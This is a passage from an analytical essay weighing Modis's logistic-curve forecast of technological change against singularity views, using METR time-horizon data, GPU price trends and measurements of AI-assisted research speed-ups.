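Modis raised what may be the most serious objection himself, in an afterthought to the 2012 chapter. People remember recent events better than old ones, so any list of great events will look crowded near the present. This alone, he wrote, could explain the exponential pattern. A list drawn up in another century would then show the same crowding near its own date. Somebody had told him that Facebook belonged among the milestones, and he asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. (In 2025 the AI milestone appears in his table as "Artificial intelligence, big data, social media".)

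Modis later answered that the greatest events are unlikely to be forgotten, particularly in the few centuries since the Renaissance that determine the forecast. This is a reasonable answer about forgetting, but it does not address the opposite error of overrating something new. He thinks people recognised the importance of the Internet and AI at once, but he made that judgment about AI within two years of the date he assigned to it as a turning point.

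### A hyperbola through the same dates

Korotayev plotted the pace of change against calendar time and found that a hyperbola described it almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999:

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The pace becomes infinite in 2029, so this curve has a mathematical singularity. It is also nearly equivalent to Modis's exponential. The formula makes each gap about 49 percent of the time left until 2029, so each gap is about 0.51 times the one before, close to Modis's 0.47. Modis plotted against milestone number, which made a curve with a definite end date look like ordinary exponential growth.

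Korotayev was sceptical until he fitted the same kind of curve to a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and from entirely different sources. Only one milestone has the same name and date in both lists, yet the curve fitted to Panov's list gave a singularity in 2027. This is good evidence that the pattern does not come from Modis's particular choices. It does not rule out fading memory as the cause, because the two men compiled their lists within a few years of each other and so looked back from about the same point in time. The exact date is also less certain than it seems, since Panov had calculated 2004 from his own list by another method.

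Korotayev does not expect the pace to become infinite, comparing it to world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population had followed a similar hyperbola for centuries, and that the curve would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has been below that curve since the early 1970s. Korotayev therefore reads 2029 as a sign that the acceleration is ending, and thinks the slowdown began decades ago. He agrees with Modis on this point.

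David LePoire, who also writes on the long-run growth of complexity, is more sympathetic to the logistic view. But in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, he notes that Modis's milestones cannot settle the question, because they could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. He proposes an equation that combines the two. If y is the share of the final level already reached, growth is proportional to y² under accelerating returns and to y(1 − y) on a logistic curve. LePoire makes it proportional to [y(1 − y)]², so that y rises faster than an exponential at first but still levels off. If the midpoint was around 2000, he suggests, the twenty-first century might see about as much change as the twentieth, which is less than Kurzweil expects.

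### Reasons to expect a decline

In the two recent papers, Modis adds an argument from physics. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder. Cream resting on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is coffee with the cream fully mixed in, but the swirls in between are complicated. Modis treats complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, so if entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must follow a bell curve. He concedes that the relationship does not hold in every case, since it would leave a system in equilibrium with no complexity. The analogy gives a reason to expect a peak but does not help to date it. As support for an eventual decline, he also cites a 2011 study by Magee and Devezas of social upheavals on a shorter timescale.

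Modis has a better reason to expect the peak soon, based on population growth. On his fitted curve, the yearly increase in world population was greatest in 1997, about 25 years before complexity peaks. He suggests that a newborn takes about that long to grow up and start contributing, though he accepts that the match is not proof. Korotayev also found a close link with population, but with its size rather than its yearly increase. From 8000 BC to 1950, the pace of major technological change rose almost exactly in step with the number of people alive, presumably because more people produce more inventors.

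If the pace of milestones follows the number of people, it should level off as population does, and the gaps between milestones should settle at a steady length. The gaps will lengthen soon only if the pace follows the yearly increase in population. To conclude that they will lengthen, Modis adapts the economist Robin Hanson's remark that population decline implies innovation decline. He replaces population decline with a decline in population's *rate of growth*, which makes the claim much stronger. Both versions assume that the inventors are people.

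### What would count against the forecast

The curves Modis fitted in 2025 give a minimum gap between milestones of about 26 years, so they predict no milestone as important as AI before 2049. His previous forecast missed by ten years and he kept the model. Even allowing for another ten-year error, a new milestone before about 2040 would be clear evidence against the model. If the gaps keep shrinking at their recent average rate, the next one will last about 18 years and end around 2041. At the faster rate of the 2002 exponential, it would end around 2036.

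A milestone in 2050 would fit the forecast but would not show that the pace of change is declining. The gap would be 27 years, practically the same as the last one, and a steady pace would also produce that. Modis expects the next gap, the first clearly longer one, to end between 2085 and 2092.

The test also depends on someone's judgment about what counts as a separate milestone. If a breakthrough in bioengineering came in 2032, Modis could treat it as a new milestone nine years after AI, which would be strong evidence against his model, or he could add it to the AI cluster and shift the cluster's average date slightly. His method has no rule for choosing between these options in advance.

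## What measured trends and AI progress have done since 2012

In his 2012 chapter, Modis also made forecasts that can be checked without judging what counts as a turning point. He named four familiar trends that he thought were levelling off or soon would, and gave a level or a date for each.

| Trend | Forecast in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | Less than 8 times the 2012 level, flat by the late 2020s | About 30 times by 2022–23 |
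| Internet users, US | Stop at 72% | 83% in 2023 |
| Internet users, EU | Little more than 67% | Over 90% |
| Internet users, elsewhere | 33% after ten years | Roughly 60% in 2022 |
| US GDP | Growth slows from 2013 | Larger yearly increases than before |
| Microsoft Windows | Growth ends by the late 2020s | Longest gap between versions so far, 2015–2021 |

### The four forecasts

For transistors, Modis relied on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more chip generations. Three doublings would multiply the count by eight, which he treated as an upper limit because growth on an S-curve slows gradually. Intel's Poulson processor, the next data point on his chart, had 3.1 billion transistors, which puts the limit at about 25 billion, though the chart stops at 10 billion. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion by Apple's count, including those in a large graphics processor. AMD's Genoa server processor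 of 2022 has about 90 billion without a graphics processor, spread over 13 small chips in one package. Either figure implies a doubling every two years or slightly more, close to the old pace. Modis could reasonably call multi-chip packages a new S-curve, but he expected a lull of about 20 years before the next one.

The internet forecast failed by more. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that 83 percent of Americans aged three and over used the internet in 2023, and Eurostat's figure for Europeans aged 16 to 74 is above 90 percent. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 5.3 billion people were online in 2022, including roughly 60 percent of people outside the US and the EU. Modis expected Africa, China and India to come online eventually, but only after a decade of slow growth while they built the infrastructure. Cheap mobile phones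 made much of that infrastructure unnecessary. Even a perfect forecast would not have been evidence about the singularity because, as Kurzweil had objected, user numbers have to level off.

GDP is a fairer test, because Kurzweil's book included a graph of American GDP as an example of exponential growth. Modis thought the economy had almost reached the midpoint of an S-curve, after which each year's increase should be smaller than the last. According to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, real GDP grew by about $0.3 trillion a year between 2000 and 2012 and by about $0.5 trillion a year between 2012 and 2024. The first period includes a deep recession, but the increases have not shrunk. The figures don't fit Kurzweil's exponential well either, since growth has averaged about 2.4 percent a year since 2012, against roughly 3.5 percent in the second half of the twentieth century.

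Modis preferred the S-curve because its chi-square was 1,112, compared with 3,250 for the exponential. With about 80 years of data, a good fit would have had a chi-square of roughly 80. Unless he set the errors far too small, neither curve described the economy well, so the S-curve's better fit is little reason to trust its forecast.

Modis based the Windows forecast on his table linking shorter product lives to exhausted technology. Vista had lasted 57 percent as long as Windows XP, the longest-lived version, and Windows 7 was heading for 53 percent, so he put Windows at between 69 and 80 percent of its ceiling. Windows 10 then lasted more than six years, longer than XP and too long to fit on his chart. It is hard to say what that means under his theory, because he writes on one page that life cycles get longer as an industry matures and on the next treats shorter ones as the sign of maturity.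 Microsoft had also begun to deliver large changes as updates to Windows 10, so the time between named versions no longer measured much. The case for a singularity does not depend on the Windows forecast.

### What a dollar of computing buys

Kurzweil's preferred measure was computation per constant dollar. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he extended his graph of it to 2023, and the line was still climbing. Other data show slower growth than he had expected. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu collected prices for 470 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing) released between 2006 and 2021, and found that operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years.

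That is still exponential growth, with no sign of a ceiling, but Kurzweil had put the doubling time at about a year and thought it was getting shorter. From 2012 to 2045, doubling every year would multiply computing per dollar by more than 8 billion, while doubling every two and a half years would multiply it by about 10,000. Chips designed for AI narrow the gap somewhat because they do simpler, less precise arithmetic, and so perform more operations per dollar. Counting those operations together with the older kind shows faster progress than comparing like with like.

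### METR's time horizon

Computing power is only an input, and both Kurzweil and Vinge cared more about what machines can do with it. The most widely used measure of that is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR pays experienced professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results:

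chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. This curve is also logistic, but it describes one model's results across tasks and is not evidence about whether AI progress will level off. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

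The first paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks and found a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period, but 130.8 days since 2023. By May, the best models were so good that METR labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Citing The Information's coverage, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

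The shrinking doubling time for AI poses a difficulty for Modis's argument. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is α × (1 − p), where p is the penetration. Since p only rises, this rate only falls, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. A single logistic curve therefore cannot describe the whole history of the measure, though a series of them might, with each new technique starting a steeper curve.

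In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which makes the trend on these tasks more credible, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear that the trend holds for other work. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on problems of that kind. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons at an 80 percent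 success rate with companies' internal figures. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. The slower growth supports a sceptic's case better than the gap does, because a constant ratio between the two figures would leave the growth rate unchanged.

### An S-curve through 15 models

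Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) had already used METR's own data to make a case much like Modis's in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on that curve the fastest growth was already over. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means it typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

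This comparison gives the S-curve an advantage, and Ge and colleagues concede that it "is not fair". They fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves and scored both curves on that raw scale, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. On a logarithmic scale, predicting 4 minutes for a model whose horizon is 2 minutes is as large an error as predicting 4 hours for one whose horizon is 2 hours. On the raw scale the second error is 60 times as large, and 3,600 times as large once squared. METR's method therefore gives every model equal weight, while the S-curve mostly fits the last few. The S-curve also has three adjustable constants to the exponential's two, and neither curve was tested on models it had not been fitted to.

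Later models provide a fairer test of the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling should be less than twice that, or about four and a half hours. The curve was wrong almost as soon as it appeared, because Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is roughly nine times the ceiling.

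Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which multiplies two S-curves together. One represents the base capabilities that a language model gets from its main training, and the other represents reasoning, which comes from later training to work through problems step by step. They prove that a product of S-curves can keep rising roughly exponentially if a new factor starts rising quickly as an old one flattens, until the last factor flattens too. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that the reasoning curve would reach its own on 6 June 2026.

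This version is harder to refute, since it allows growth of less than fourfold after June 2026. But its projections matched METR's exponential until July 2026, when METR's long-run rate would give a horizon of about seven hours. Opus 4.6 had passed that five months earlier. Ge and colleagues could reply that there was another breakthrough, and their paper says that new breakthroughs would sustain the growth. If so, the forecast depends on whether there will be more breakthroughs, which cannot be determined by curve-fitting. The revised title for the ICML 2026 conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is much firmer than the argument, which is still meant only to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

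In *Will the technological singularity come soon?* (Physica A, 2025), Guangyin Jin and colleagues also combined several logistic curves to model AI development. Any such model has the same difficulty as Modis's envelope curve, because someone has to decide how many more curves are coming.

### Acceleration, and the choice of scale

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted four measures of AI progress: METR's time horizon, a general index of benchmark scores, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted the curves to the earlier data, checked their predictions against the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

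Progress had sped up on the first three. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth, and a steeper line means faster exponential growth. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. There was also only about a year of earlier data to compare.

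Epoch AI used a better method than comparing fits to old data, and it found good evidence against a slowdown up to April 2026. However, none of its eight candidates was a logistic curve, so it did not test Modis's curve directly. The three measures that accelerated also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

All of these findings depend on the scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's general index and GPT-6 Astra scores 166, which looks like steady improvement. On METR's scale, the same two models score 2 hours 17 minutes and about 40 hours, roughly a 17-fold increase. Both descriptions are correct, and nobody has a natural unit of AI ability that would show which curve has the true shape.

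Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration in those years. It cannot explain the fast doubling of time horizons since then, because longer tasks get steadily harder.

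An inflection point is sensitive to the choice of scale. On ordinary graph paper, an S-curve bends upwards and then downwards. On logarithmic paper, the same curve starts out straight and only bends downwards, so it has no inflection point. This did not matter for Modis's oil and population curves, because barrels and people are obvious units, but AI has no such unit, so the date of an inflection depends partly on the unit someone chose.

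### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

There is now some direct evidence in AI of the feedback on which Kurzweil based his forecast. METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their tentative guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included.

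Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. However, a small experiment supports the same conclusion. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, each with a randomly assigned AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a 1.8-fold speedup between two models on one task well suited to AI.

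Faster research does not by itself mean runaway growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, more carefully divides the feedback into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. METR's findings persuaded him that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. But experiments also need computing power, and if that runs short, extra labour will achieve less and less.

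Modis's logistic curve is consistent with all of this, because it combines Kurzweil's feedback with a slowing effect that strengthens as growth nears its ceiling. A speed-up at Anthropic is evidence that the feedback is strong, and the slowing effect has been weak so far. The supply of chips, electricity and new ideas will determine how soon it becomes significant.

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week is one measurement, and calculating a growth rate takes at least two on the same scale. A high level of ability is not evidence of fast growth, because a logistic curve is highest when it has almost stopped growing. The result does show that any ceiling on this measure is at least that high, which matters more for Vinge's threshold than for Kurzweil's steep growth.
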